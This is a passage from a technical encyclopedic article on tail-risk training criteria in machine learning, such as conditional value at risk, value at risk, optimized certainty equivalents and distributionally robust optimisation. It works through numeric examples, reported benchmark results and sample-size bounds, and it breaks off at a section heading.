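# Tail-risk objectives in machine learning: conditional value at risk and related training criteria

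## Average loss, worst-case loss and the tail between them

Ordinary training minimizes a machine-learning model's average loss, while a tail-risk objective minimizes its worst losses. The most common tail-risk objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen percentage of cases with the highest losses, such as the worst 5%. Researchers in mathematical finance developed its theory around 2000 to measure the risk of investment portfolios. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it for classifiers, systems that act in an environment, and language models. It appeals to people willing to give up a little typical performance to make rare bad outcomes less bad, including those worried about catastrophic failures of advanced AI.

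### Losses and ordinary training

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters, that turns an input, such as a medical scan, into an output, such as a diagnosis. A loss function assigns each output a number that is close to zero if the output is good and larger if it is bad. The loss distribution describes how likely each loss is across all the cases the model may be given. If L is the loss on a random case, the expected loss, E[L], is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.

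Developers have only a sample of the possible cases, the training examples, and they look for parameters that make the average loss on this sample small. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). For neural networks, they usually do it by gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of examples and calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the batch's average loss. It moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new batches, often many thousands of times. Small batches suffice because the objective is an average, and the average loss over a random batch is a noisy estimate of the average over all the training examples.

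Reinforcement learning differs in that the model chooses an action in each situation, following a rule called a policy. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a car journey, and the return is the total reward the policy collects in it. Each episode is one case, and its loss is the negative of its return.

The average loss can fall while a few cases go terribly wrong. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) gives the examples of an autonomous vehicle that strays a few extra centimetres as it passes another, and of a slightly too large dose of a lethal compound. A developer could instead minimise the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss on any case that can occur. But then one unusual case, perhaps a mislabelled example, may determine the whole model, because the losses on all other cases don't affect the objective.

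### Two models with the same average

Suppose there are 100 equally likely cases. Model A has a loss of 1 on every case. Model B has a loss of 0 on 99 cases and 100 on the remaining one. Both have an expected loss of 1, so the average gives no reason to prefer either, but their worst-case losses are 1 and 100.

To describe what lies between these two summaries, fix a tail level α, the fraction of worst cases that matter to the developer. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that the model exceeds in at most a fraction α of cases:

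VaR(α) = the smallest η such that P(L ≤ η) ≥ 1 − α

VaR is a quantile of the loss distribution, a cut-off with a stated share of the cases below it. CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. (Expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile are other names for CVaR.)

At α = 0.05, model B has a VaR of 0, because its loss exceeds 0 in only 1% of cases, within the permitted 5%. Its worst five cases out of 100 are one with a loss of 100 and four with a loss of 0, so its CVaR is 100/5 = 20. At α = 0.01, the tail contains only the case with a loss of 100, so its CVaR is 100.

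| Tail level α | VaR of A | CVaR of A | VaR of B | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

By VaR at the 5% level, model B is the safer of the two. If its single bad loss rose from 100 to a million, its VaR would remain 0, while its CVaR would rise to 200,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, regard this as a very serious shortcoming because VaR gives "no handle on the extent of the losses" beyond the threshold. VaR can also jump as α changes. Model B's VaR is 0 at α = 0.01 but 100 at any smaller α, whereas CVaR changes continuously with α.

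CVaR equals the expected loss at α = 1, where the tail is the whole distribution, and approaches the worst-case loss as α shrinks towards 0. With finitely many cases, it reaches the worst-case loss before α reaches 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR, VaR and the maximum loss coincide once the worst case has a probability above α. With 100 training examples, using any α below 0.01 therefore amounts to training on the single worst example.

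Model B shows that CVaR can differ from the average of the losses above VaR, which is a common shorthand for it. At α = 0.05, model B has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 20. The only loss strictly above VaR is 100, and the losses at or above VaR average 1 because they include every case. Neither average equals CVaR because 99% of the probability sits at a loss of exactly 0, and the 5% tail needs only part of it. Rockafellar and Uryasev's general definition takes just enough to fill the tail, which here is 4 of those 99 percentage points. CVaR is then a weighted average in which 80% of the tail has a loss of 0 and 20% has a loss of 100, which gives 20. This matters in machine learning because a training set is finite, so its probability is always concentrated at individual loss values.

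Developers who work with samples often use a simpler method. They sort the N losses, round αN up to a whole number, and average that many of the largest. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the empirical estimate of CVaR. The estimate equals the exact CVaR when αN is a whole number. For model B at α = 0.025, however, αN is 2.5, so the method averages the three largest losses and gives 33.3, while the exact CVaR is 40.

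Notation varies between papers, so it is easy to read a result backwards. Here a high loss is bad and α is the fraction of cases in the tail, so a smaller α makes the objective more cautious. Finance papers usually give the share of cases outside the tail, such as 0.95 or 0.99, and some call that share α. Löhr and colleagues write τ for the tail fraction. Reinforcement learning researchers often apply CVaR to returns, where low values are bad. The CVaR of returns at 0.05 is the average return over the worst 5% of episodes, so higher is better. Reversing its sign turns it into a CVaR of losses.

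### Coherence, and why VaR lacks it

VaR was the established measure in finance, and regulators had written it into their rules. The theoretical case against it dates from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, who set out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have and gave the name "coherent" to measures that have all four. In terms of losses, they are:

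- Monotonicity: if one decision never leads to a larger loss than another, whatever happens, then its risk is no larger.
- Translation: adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

VaR is not subadditive, because the VaR of a combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. If two systems fail independently, each in 3% of cases with a loss of 100, then at α = 0.05 each has a VaR of 0, because 3% is below 5%. At least one of them fails in 1 − 0.97² = 5.9% of cases, which is above 5%, so the VaR of their total loss is 100. The CVaR is 60 for each system and about 102 for their total loss. This is less than the sum of 120, as it should be, since the systems rarely fail at the same time.

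VaR's lack of subadditivity is a practical problem for banks. Heath, a co-author of the paper *Coherent Measures of Risk*, complained in a talk of the same title that using VaR can discourage diversification and does not let a firm divide a risk limit among its activities. Machine-learning developers seldom add up the losses of separate systems, so the diversification argument matters less to them. But subadditivity and positive homogeneity together imply convexity, which makes minimisation easier because any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. VaR computed from samples can have many separate local minima. It can also fail to show which parameter changes reduce losses. In model B at α = 0.05, a parameter change that halves the one bad loss leaves VaR unchanged.

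The choice between the measures makes no difference if losses follow a normal distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, show that VaR and CVaR then each equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (about 1.64 and 2.06 at α = 0.05). Among portfolios with the same mean, the one with the least variance therefore also has the least VaR and CVaR. The measures can give different rankings when the distribution is lopsided or has a heavy tail, as model B's does.

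### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Minimising CVaR straight from its definition is awkward. To average the worst 5% of cases one must first know which cases they are, and that changes with every change to the model. The main contribution of the 1999 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2000, was a way round this:

CVaR(α) = min over η of { η + E[(L − η)+] / α }

Here η is a trial threshold, and (L − η)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds it, or 0 if it does not. For model B at α = 0.05 and η = 0, the excess is 100 in 1% of cases, so the expected excess is 1. Dividing by 0.05 and adding η gives 20, which is the CVaR. Other thresholds give larger values, such as 10 + 0.9/0.05 = 28 for η = 10 and −1 + 2/0.05 = 39 for η = −1.

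Raising η by a small step raises the first term by that step and lowers the second by the step times P(L > η)/α, because every case above the threshold now has a smaller excess. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of cases lie above η, and rises once fewer do. The minimum is at the VaR, where the share of cases above η passes through α. There the formula equals the VaR plus the average excess over it in the tail, which is the average loss in the tail. Sometimes a whole range of thresholds gives the minimum. For model B at α = 0.01, every η from 0 to 100 gives 100, and the VaR is the lower end of that range.

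VaR is where the minimum occurs, and CVaR is the minimum value. Rockafellar and Uryasev attribute the different behaviour of VaR and CVaR to the general fact that the minimum value of an optimisation problem changes smoothly with its inputs, while the location of the minimum can jump.

In training, a developer can find the best model and the best threshold at once, because both are minimisations, and doesn't need to calculate each model's tail separately. Minimising η + E[(L − η)+]/α over the model's parameters and η together yields a model with the smallest CVaR, and gives its VaR with little or no extra work. If models A and B were the only two candidates, the joint minimum at α = 0.05 would be model A with η = 1 and a value of 1, against 20 at best for model B. Apart from the first η, the objective is an expectation, so it can be estimated from random examples, as in ordinary training.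 Only cases above the threshold contribute to this expectation, each by its excess multiplied by 1/α.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's applications were financial. In one, they looked for the best mix of the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company shares. They assumed normally distributed returns, so they could use the minimum-variance solution as a benchmark. When the loss is linear in the decision, as it is for a portfolio, using a finite sample turns the problem into a linear programme, which standard software can solve even for large numbers of instruments.

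The two-step and joint minimisations are equivalent for any model, but a search is guaranteed to find the global minimum only when the loss is convex in the parameters, and a neural network's loss is not. The convexity results also assume that the decision does not affect the probabilities of the random events. In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions help determine which episodes occur, so this assumption fails too.

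Training against a threshold also changes what a model learns to predict. Löhr and colleagues give a small example with two classes whose true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best prediction matches these probabilities. If only the part of the loss above a threshold of 0.5 counts, the best prediction is about 0.61 and 0.39. At a probability of 0.61, the likelier class's loss is already down to 0.5, so raising that probability further has no benefit and increases the loss when the rarer class occurs. The predicted probabilities therefore no longer match the true frequencies, and a developer who needs calibrated probabilities has to weigh this against the smaller tail.

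### Support vector machines as an early case

One machine learning method minimised CVaR before anyone described it that way. A support vector machine separates two classes of points with a plane placed as far as possible from the nearest points. In 2000 Schölkopf and colleagues introduced a version with a parameter ν, between 0 and 1, which caps the share of training points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the plane. In *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score*, Gotoh and Takeda (2004) built a classifier by directly minimising a CVaR calculated from each point's distance from the plane, and proved that it was equivalent to the ν version under some parameter settings.

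In *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, Takeda and Sugiyama (2008) proved that an extended form of the ν-support vector machine, in which ν can take its full range, exactly minimises the CVaR of the training loss with α equal to ν. The loss on a training point is its distance from the separating plane, with a minus sign if the point lies on the correct side. A point three units from the plane on the correct side has a loss of −3, and a point one unit away on the wrong side has a loss of 1. The original hard-margin machine, which tolerates no violations, minimises the loss of the single worst point.

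In finance, CVaR was a more cautious replacement for VaR, but Takeda and Sugiyama present it as a relaxation of worst-case training that is less sensitive to a single outlier. They also show that when the CVaR is negative, the error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most ν plus a term that shrinks as the CVaR falls. A smaller ν reduces the first term of this bound, but it also raises the lowest CVaR that any plane can reach, which increases the second term. When the classes overlap and ν is small enough for that lowest CVaR to be positive, the optimisation problem is no longer convex, and Takeda and Sugiyama had to devise a more elaborate search to find the best plane.

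## Choosing a criterion and how much of the tail it covers

In a support vector machine, the tail is taken over training points, and the developer sets only ν. To use a tail objective with another kind of model, the developer first has to decide what to take the tail over, then choose a criterion and the size of α.

### What varies from case to case

In ordinary supervised learning the cases are examples, so the tail contains the inputs on which the model does worst, such as scans of patients with an unusual anatomy. But the loss can also vary for a single input, because a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. Adversarial training, the usual defence, searches for the most damaging change to each training image within a set limit and trains the model on the result. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a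 compromise between this worst case and the average over random changes. The classifier should withstand all but a fraction ρ of the random changes to each image, so ρ plays the role of α. The tail here consists of the worst changes to each image, and training still averages over images.

A tail over images and a tail over perturbations can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose there are 100 images with 100 possible perturbations each, and that a failure has a loss of 100. With α = 0.05:

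| | Fails on one image, under every perturbation | Fails on every image, under one perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR over images, using each image's average loss | 20 | 1 |
| CVaR over perturbations, averaged over images | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR over all pairs of image and perturbation | 20 | 20 |

The same question arises with language models because they generate text partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a harmless answer may get a dangerous one on the next attempt. That rare answer hardly changes a tail taken over prompts, where each prompt counts by its average loss, but it can dominate a tail taken over the answers to that prompt.

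In reinforcement learning, a case is usually a whole episode. Löhr and colleagues use a small grid driving task where the short route crosses three hazardous cells. That route has a better average reward than the safe detour, but the car crashes in about 27% of drives on it. If the three cells are equally dangerous and independent, each crossing has about a 10% chance of a crash. At α = 0.2, the VaR of a single crossing is then the loss of a safe crossing, while the VaR of the whole drive is the loss of a crash. The right unit is normally the one in which people experience the harm, here the whole drive.

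### Quantiles and quantile regression

VaR is a quantile, and there is a loss function whose average is smallest at a quantile. For an outcome y and a prediction q, the quantile loss, or pinball loss, is

pinball loss = (1 − α)(y − q) if y ≥ q, and α(q − y) if y < q

A hospital might predict how many days each patient will stay. At α = 0.05, a prediction one day too short has a loss of 0.95, and one a day too long has a loss of 0.05. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by 0.95 per day for every patient who stays longer than predicted and increases it by 0.05 per day for every patient who leaves earlier. These changes balance when 5% of patients stay longer. Quantile regression trains a model on this loss, so for each input the model learns the value that the outcome exceeds in 5% of similar cases. A model that minimises squared error learns the average outcome instead.

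*A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2023) gives another form of the same objective, E|y − q| − (1 − 2α)q. It differs from twice the average pinball loss only by a term that does not involve q, so both are minimized by the same quantile. At α = 0.5 it becomes the average absolute error, and the model learns the median.

Quantile regression is still empirical risk minimisation, because it minimises an average of pinball losses. It gives a forecast of how bad an outcome may be and does nothing to make the outcome better. Still, it is a close relative of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. If the outcome is a model's own loss L and the prediction is a single threshold η, then

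E[pinball loss] = α × { η + E[(L − η)+] / α − E[L] }

Since E[L] does not depend on η, the same threshold minimises both expressions. The smallest average pinball loss is α times CVaR minus the expected loss, or α × (CVaR − E[L]). For model B from the earlier example, which has a loss of 100 on one case in 100 and 0 on the rest, the minimum is 0.05 × (20 − 1) = 0.95 at α = 0.05.

How far an outcome lies above the quantile does not affect what quantile regression learns. In the hospital, a 400-day stay raises the prediction no more than a 40-day stay, as long as both exceed the prediction. Because a model's own VaR is hard to minimise, Holland and Tanabe suggest using quantiles for evaluation and a more convenient objective for training.

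### Criteria that use the size of the losses

Many of the alternatives belong to one family, the optimized certainty equivalents, which Ben-Tal and Teboulle proposed in 1986. For losses, the definition is

OCE(L) = min over θ of { θ + E[φ(L − θ)] }

The function φ must be convex and nondecreasing, with φ(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at 0. We can read θ as an amount of loss accepted for certain, and φ as the weighting of the uncertain remainder. An excess above θ may add more than its size to the objective, and a shortfall below θ may subtract less than its size. Setting φ(x) = x gives the expected loss. Setting φ(x) = (x)+/α gives CVaR, and the definition becomes the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Holland and Tanabe show that every member of the family is at least as large as the expected loss, and is convex in the model's parameters whenever the loss on each example is.

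With φ(x) = (e^(γx) − 1)/γ, where γ is positive, the result is the tilted risk, which finance researchers call entropic risk. Its minimum over θ has a closed form:

tilted risk = (1/γ) × log E[e^(γL)]

For model B at γ = 0.1, the expectation is 0.99 + 0.01 × e^10, or about 221. Its natural logarithm is 5.4, and dividing that by 0.1 gives a score of 54. Model A, which has a loss of 1 on every case, scores 1 at any γ. Model B scores 1.7 at γ = 0.01 and 95 at γ = 1, so γ moves the criterion from the average towards the worst case, as α does for CVaR. But γ does not correspond to any share of cases. Robey and colleagues complain that this makes γ hard to interpret, and that gradients become unstable when γ is large.

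The meaning of γ also depends on the units of the loss. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to offset financial risks, notes that entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. If every loss of model B grows tenfold, its CVaR at α = 0.05 grows from 20 to 200, but its tilted risk at γ = 0.1 grows from 54 to about 954. A developer who rescales the loss without rescaling γ therefore changes the objective.

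A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the loss quantiles, so the weight on a loss depends on its rank, and the weight never falls as the losses get worse. CVaR is a spectral risk measure that gives zero weight to the best 1 − α of cases and equal weight to the rest. Half the expected loss plus half the CVaR is also a spectral risk measure, but it gives some weight to every case.

Model C shows how these criteria differ. It has a loss of 20 on five of 100 cases and 0 on the other 95, so its average loss is also 1.

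| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Model C | What has no effect on the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | How unevenly the loss falls |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | The size of losses beyond the cut-off |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 20 | Differences among losses below the cut-off, and how the tail's total is divided |
| Half expected loss, half CVaR | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | How the tail's total is divided |
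| Tilted risk, γ = 0.1 | 1 | 54 | 2.8 | Nothing |
| Worst-case loss | 1 | 100 | 20 | Every loss except the largest |

CVaR at the 5% level is the same for model B, with one disaster, and model C, with five moderate failures. A developer who considers the disaster worse can lower α, use the tilted risk, or choose a spectral measure with weights that increase further into the tail. One such measure is the average of CVaR at 0.05 and CVaR at 0.01, which is 60 for model B and 20 for model C.

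Sources disagree about whether the mean plus a multiple of the variance belongs to the family. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) lists it as a member, with φ(x) = x + βx², and the formula does produce it. Holland and Tanabe exclude it because this φ decreases when x is far enough below zero. As a result, minimising this criterion may make a model worse on good cases. With β = 1, a model with a loss of 10 on every case scores 10. If the loss falls to 0 on half of the cases, the mean drops to 5 but the variance is 25, so the score rises to 30.

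These distinctions matter only when the loss can take more than two values. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) shows that when the loss is always 0 or 1, a model with the lowest error rate also minimises every quantile and every optimized certainty equivalent of the loss.

### CVaR as the worst reweighting of the data

CVaR has a second definition that makes α much easier to choose. Give each case a weight ratio w, the number by which its probability is multiplied. The ratios must average 1, so that the new probabilities still sum to 1, and none may exceed 1/α. CVaR is the largest average loss that any such reweighting can produce:

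CVaR(α) = max over w of E[wL], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

With N equally likely cases, the largest average comes from raising the probability of the worst case to the cap, then the next worst, and so on until no probability is left. The result is the average of the worst αN cases. In model B at α = 0.05, the cap of 20 raises the probability of the bad case from 1% to 20% and leaves 80% for the other cases, so the average is 20.

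The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula leads to the same place. For any threshold η and any permitted w,

E[wL] = η + E[w(L − η)] ≤ η + E[w(L − η)+] ≤ η + E[(L − η)+] / α

The equality holds because w averages 1, and the last step uses the cap on w. So no reweighted average loss exceeds the formula's value at any η. When η is the VaR, and w equals the cap for every loss above the VaR and zero for every loss below it, both inequalities become equalities.

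Averaging the loss over a group that makes up a share p of the data is the same as multiplying its members' probabilities by 1/p and everyone else's by 0. If p is at least α, this reweighting respects the cap, so the group's average loss is at most the CVaR. For example, if the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2, no group with at least 5% of the data has an average loss above 2. Nobody has to know in advance which groups matter or record who belongs to them. The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. If losses are never negative, a group with 1% of the data can have an average loss of up to five times this CVaR, and the bad case in model B reaches that limit.

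Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains against the worst reweighting of the data within a stated limit. One such limit is the cap of 1/α on the weight ratio, which is an example's new probability divided by its old one. Other limits restrict a divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the weight ratio under the new probabilities. The χ² divergence, in the form Holland and Tanabe use, is half the average squared difference between the weight ratio and 1 under the old probabilities. Moving all the probability onto a group with 5% of the data gives a KL divergence of log 20, about 3, and a χ² divergence of 9.5. A limit of that size covers every such group, as a cap of 20 does.

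The three limits provide this cover with different degrees of pessimism. For model B, the worst average is 20 under CVaR's cap, about 44 under the χ² limit and about 77 under the KL limit. The divergence limits also allow reweightings that concentrate on a single case, and under the KL limit the bad case's probability can rise from 1% to 77%. CVaR is the least pessimistic of the three for a developer who wants to cover all groups above a certain size.

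The worst average under a χ² limit ε is the mean plus √(2ε × variance), as long as no weight would have to be negative. For model B this is 1 + √(19 × 99). DRO researchers have used this relationship to penalise variance while keeping the objective convex. The worst average under a KL limit is the smallest value, over all γ, of the tilted risk plus ε/γ. Because γ adjusts to the losses, the problem with units disappears. This measure is the entropic value at risk, which *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) classes as coherent, unlike tilted risk at a fixed γ.

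Reweighting can only increase the weight of cases already in the data. In the driving task, Löhr and colleagues' agents planned from a fixed dataset with a limited number of visits to each hazardous cell. Until the data contained a crash, the estimated crash probability was zero, and multiplying it by twenty left it at zero. The agent that minimised CVaR under this estimate took the short route. Another agent, which planned against the worst crash probability still plausible given so few visits, took the detour and never crashed.

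### From α = 1 to α = 0

Lowering α from 1 to 0 moves the objective from the expected loss to the worst case. As α falls, the guarantee extends to smaller groups, but fewer training examples fall in the tail, so the developer needs more data. The developer would also give up more average performance to reduce tail losses. Suppose the only way to remove model B's failure is to accept a constant loss c on every case. Model B's CVaR is 1/α for any α down to 0.01, so the constant model has the lower CVaR whenever c is below 1/α. At α = 0.5, the developer would accept a constant loss of up to 2. At α = 0.05, the limit is 20, which is twenty times model B's average loss.

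When losses are never negative, the model that minimises CVaR has an average loss at most 1/α times the smallest achievable average. Its average loss is at most its own CVaR, which is at most the CVaR of the model with the smallest average loss, and that is at most 1/α times the smallest average. The actual increase in average loss is usually much smaller, but the bound is a reason to avoid a smaller α than the application needs. A sensible starting value for α is the share of the data in the smallest group the developer wants to cover, or the frequency of the most common unacceptable failure.

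Wong, Huang and colleagues (2022) used *RiskyZoo*, a software library for training and comparing models under different risk criteria, on data with a majority and a minority group. Of all the criteria they tried, CVaR gave the lowest loss on the minority and the highest on the majority. Wrong labels are also a problem for CVaR, because a small α concentrates training on the largest losses, and many of those can come from mislabelled examples. When the researchers corrupted the training labels but left the test labels clean, the lowest test losses came from entropic risk, which can give less weight to large losses if γ is negative, and from trimmed risk, which drops the largest and smallest losses.

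RiskyZoo uses α for the share of cases below the cut-off, so the "CVaR at 0.05" it reports for image classifiers is the average loss over the worst 95% of cases. For ResNet-18, that CVaR is 1.31, barely above the average loss of 1.25 over all cases.

### Measured trade-offs with perturbed images

Robey and colleagues give some of the clearest measurements of what is lost by training on a tail objective. They started from the quantile, the loss that only a fraction ρ of an image's perturbations exceed. Because the quantile is hard to minimise, they trained on the CVaR of the loss over random perturbations, which is its tightest convex upper bound. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a perturbation could shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The last two columns show the percentage of test images that a classifier labelled correctly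 under at least 95% or 99% of random perturbations.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack | 95% of perturbations | 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | 94.38 | 1.25 | 84.20 | 79.17 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.90 | 82.32 |
| Adversarial training (DALE) | 84.83 | 50.02 | 83.53 | 82.90 |
| CVaR over perturbations | 93.82 | 0.71 | 90.63 | 88.55 |

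Compared with ordinary training, CVaR training lost about half a percentage point on unaltered images and gained more than nine points on the strictest measure, while adversarial training lost about ten points on unaltered images. Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six points over all other methods, but their table shows a lead of 5.65 over DALE. The lead was smaller on house numbers (91.74 against 89.92 for the best alternative) and smaller still on handwritten digits (98.54 against 98.34).

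As the column for attacks shows, this choice of tail leaves out perturbations chosen by an attacker. Under attack, the CVaR-trained classifier was right on only 0.71% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly worse than ordinary training. Robey and colleagues' theory helps to explain why. For two classes with bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions, they prove that the accuracy lost by withstanding all but a fixed fraction of perturbations shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, however small the fraction, while the accuracy lost by withstanding every perturbation does not vanish. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random perturbation points in a direction that hardly affects the classifier, but an attacker looks for the rare direction that does. In their experiments, lowering ρ raised accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

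Later work is less favourable to the CVaR method. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. In most cases adversarial training beat the methods designed for random perturbations, both under attack and under random perturbations, with little or no extra computation. The specialised methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. So a developer who can accept some loss of ordinary accuracy may do better with the worst-case objective, even if only random noise matters.

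In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) trained on adversarial examples but gave the least weight to those with the highest loss, the opposite of what a tail objective does. They report consistent gains in the share of perturbations that the classifier withstands. This makes sense if the aim is to increase that share, because training on perturbations the classifier cannot learn to withstand does not raise it.

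### Targets that miss the harm

Counting successes also has a flaw, which Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) identified in *It Begins with a Boundary* for the original quantile version of Robey and colleagues' objective. If a classifier mislabels an image but labels nearly all its perturbations correctly, the image adds nothing to the objective. A classifier can therefore score perfectly while mislabeling the training images themselves, as long as the region of error around each one is small enough. Bungert and colleagues instead count an image as a failure if the classifier mislabels either the image itself or more than the permitted share of its perturbations.

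CVaR reduces the problem of ignoring losses beyond the quantile. If each error has a loss of 1, the permitted share is 0.05, and the model errs on 4% of an image's perturbations, the quantile is 0 and CVaR is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. When training with a graded loss, a developer can catch the same fault by recording CVaR, or simply the largest losses, alongside the quantile. If the quantile improves while the losses beyond it grow, as in a move from model A to model B, that is a sign that the training target is wrong.

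No criterion can correct a loss that ranks harms in the wrong order. Two of the image classifiers that Wong and colleagues assessed, Inception and ResNet-18, both label about 70% of images correctly, but their average losses are 1.83 and 1.25. Accuracy doesn't measure how confidently a model is wrong. The usual logarithmic loss does, but confidence is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier gives a harmless mole a 1% probability of being harmless, for a loss of 4.6, and gives a melanoma a 30% probability of being a melanoma, for a loss of 1.2. The mole is much more likely to land in the tail, so CVaR training would reduce the loss on false alarms while the missed cancer stays below the threshold.

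Multiplying the loss on melanomas by 10 raises the loss on the missed cancer to 12 and puts it in the tail. The factor of 10 has to come from a judgement about how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy, since the training data contain only images and labels.

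## How much data a tail estimate needs

Once the loss and α are fixed, the developer has to estimate CVaR from a finite sample. Only about αn of the n cases fall in the tail, the worst fraction α. A test set of 10,000 cases has about 500 tail cases at α = 0.05 and 100 at α = 0.01.

Model B, which has a loss of 100 on 1% of cases and 0 on the rest, has a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.05. Suppose a developer estimates this by testing the model on 100 random cases. 37% of such samples contain no bad case and give an estimated CVaR of 0. Another 37% contain exactly one bad case and give the correct value of 20. The remaining 26% contain two or more and give 40 or more. With 10,000 cases, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 20 to about 2.

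### The effective sample size

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows how the error depends on α. With the threshold η at the VaR, CVaR is the average of η + (L − η)+/α. Suppose all losses lie in a range of width B. The excess (L − η)+ is then at most B, and it is positive in at most a fraction α of cases, so its average square is at most αB² and its standard deviation at most B√α. Dividing by α gives B/√α, and averaging over n independent cases divides this by √n:

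standard error of the CVaR estimate ≲ B/√(αn)

The sample threshold differs slightly from the true VaR, but this adds only a smaller error because the formula is usually almost flat near its minimum. The average loss has a standard error of at most B/(2√n). Therefore αn plays the same role in the error of a tail estimate as n does in the error of an average, and can be called the effective sample size.

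| Tail level α | Cases for an error of B/10 | Cases for an error of B/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| One in a million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| One in a billion | 100 billion | 10 trillion |

For the average loss, 25 cases are enough for an error of B/10. In most applications, nobody can collect 100 billion independent test cases, so estimates of such rare tails have to extrapolate from more frequent losses. Tail gradients are also noisy in gradient descent, because a small batch of n cases contains only about αn tail cases.

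A cruder argument, which uses only the bound (L − η)+/α ≤ B/α, gives an error of B/(α√n). At α = 0.01 this is ten times the error above, so it would require a hundred times as many cases for the same accuracy. Both forms appear in the literature. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, Brown gave the first bounds for CVaR estimates in 2007, but their dependence on α was suboptimal in one direction, which Wang and Gao corrected in 2010.

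The sample estimate is also too low on average. It is the minimum over η of a noisy curve, and that minimum is on average no higher than the minimum of the true curve. For model B at α = 0.01, a sample of 100 gives an estimate of 100 if it contains a bad case and 0 if it doesn't. These estimates average 63, but the true CVaR is 100.

### Guarantees for a model that was trained on the data

The error above applies to a model that the developer fixed before drawing the sample. Training picks the model with the smallest losses on the sample, so its CVaR on the training data tends to be lower than its CVaR on new data. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on this gap.

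Mhammedi and colleagues proved a bound of the PAC-Bayesian kind, which covers a probability distribution over models instead of a single one. The developer chooses a first distribution before seeing the data, and training produces a second. The KL divergence between them measures how far training has moved. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average true CVaR of a model drawn from the second distribution is at most

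C + √(5.4 × C × K/(αn)) + 2εC + 5.4 × K/(αn)

Here C is the training-sample CVaR of the loss averaged over the drawn models. K is the KL divergence plus log(N/δ), where N is log₂(n/α) rounded up, and ε is roughly √(log(N/δ)/(2αn)). Outside the logarithm, α appears only in the product αn.

The proof uses the worst-case reweighting of the true distribution. Under that reweighting, CVaR is an ordinary average, so standard results about averages apply. In a sample, the weights average only approximately 1, and ε accounts for the difference.

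With a million examples and α = 0.01, there are 10,000 tail cases. For a model fixed in advance, the KL divergence is 0, and a measured CVaR of 0.2 means that the true CVaR is at most 0.24 with 95% confidence. If the measured CVaR is 0, the bound falls to 0.004, because two of the three added terms shrink with C. With 10,000 examples, the bound for a measured CVaR of 0.2 is 0.91. If training has moved the distribution by a KL divergence of 1,000, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, even with a million examples.

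Lee and co-workers proved earlier bounds for the whole family of optimized certainty equivalents. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, describe these as limited to bounded or light-tailed losses. Any argument that covers the family through the slope of φ gives CVaR the cruder factor of 1/α, because φ(x) = (x)+/α has a slope of 1/α. Such general bounds are therefore looser than CVaR-specific ones when α is small.

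### When a few losses dominate the tail

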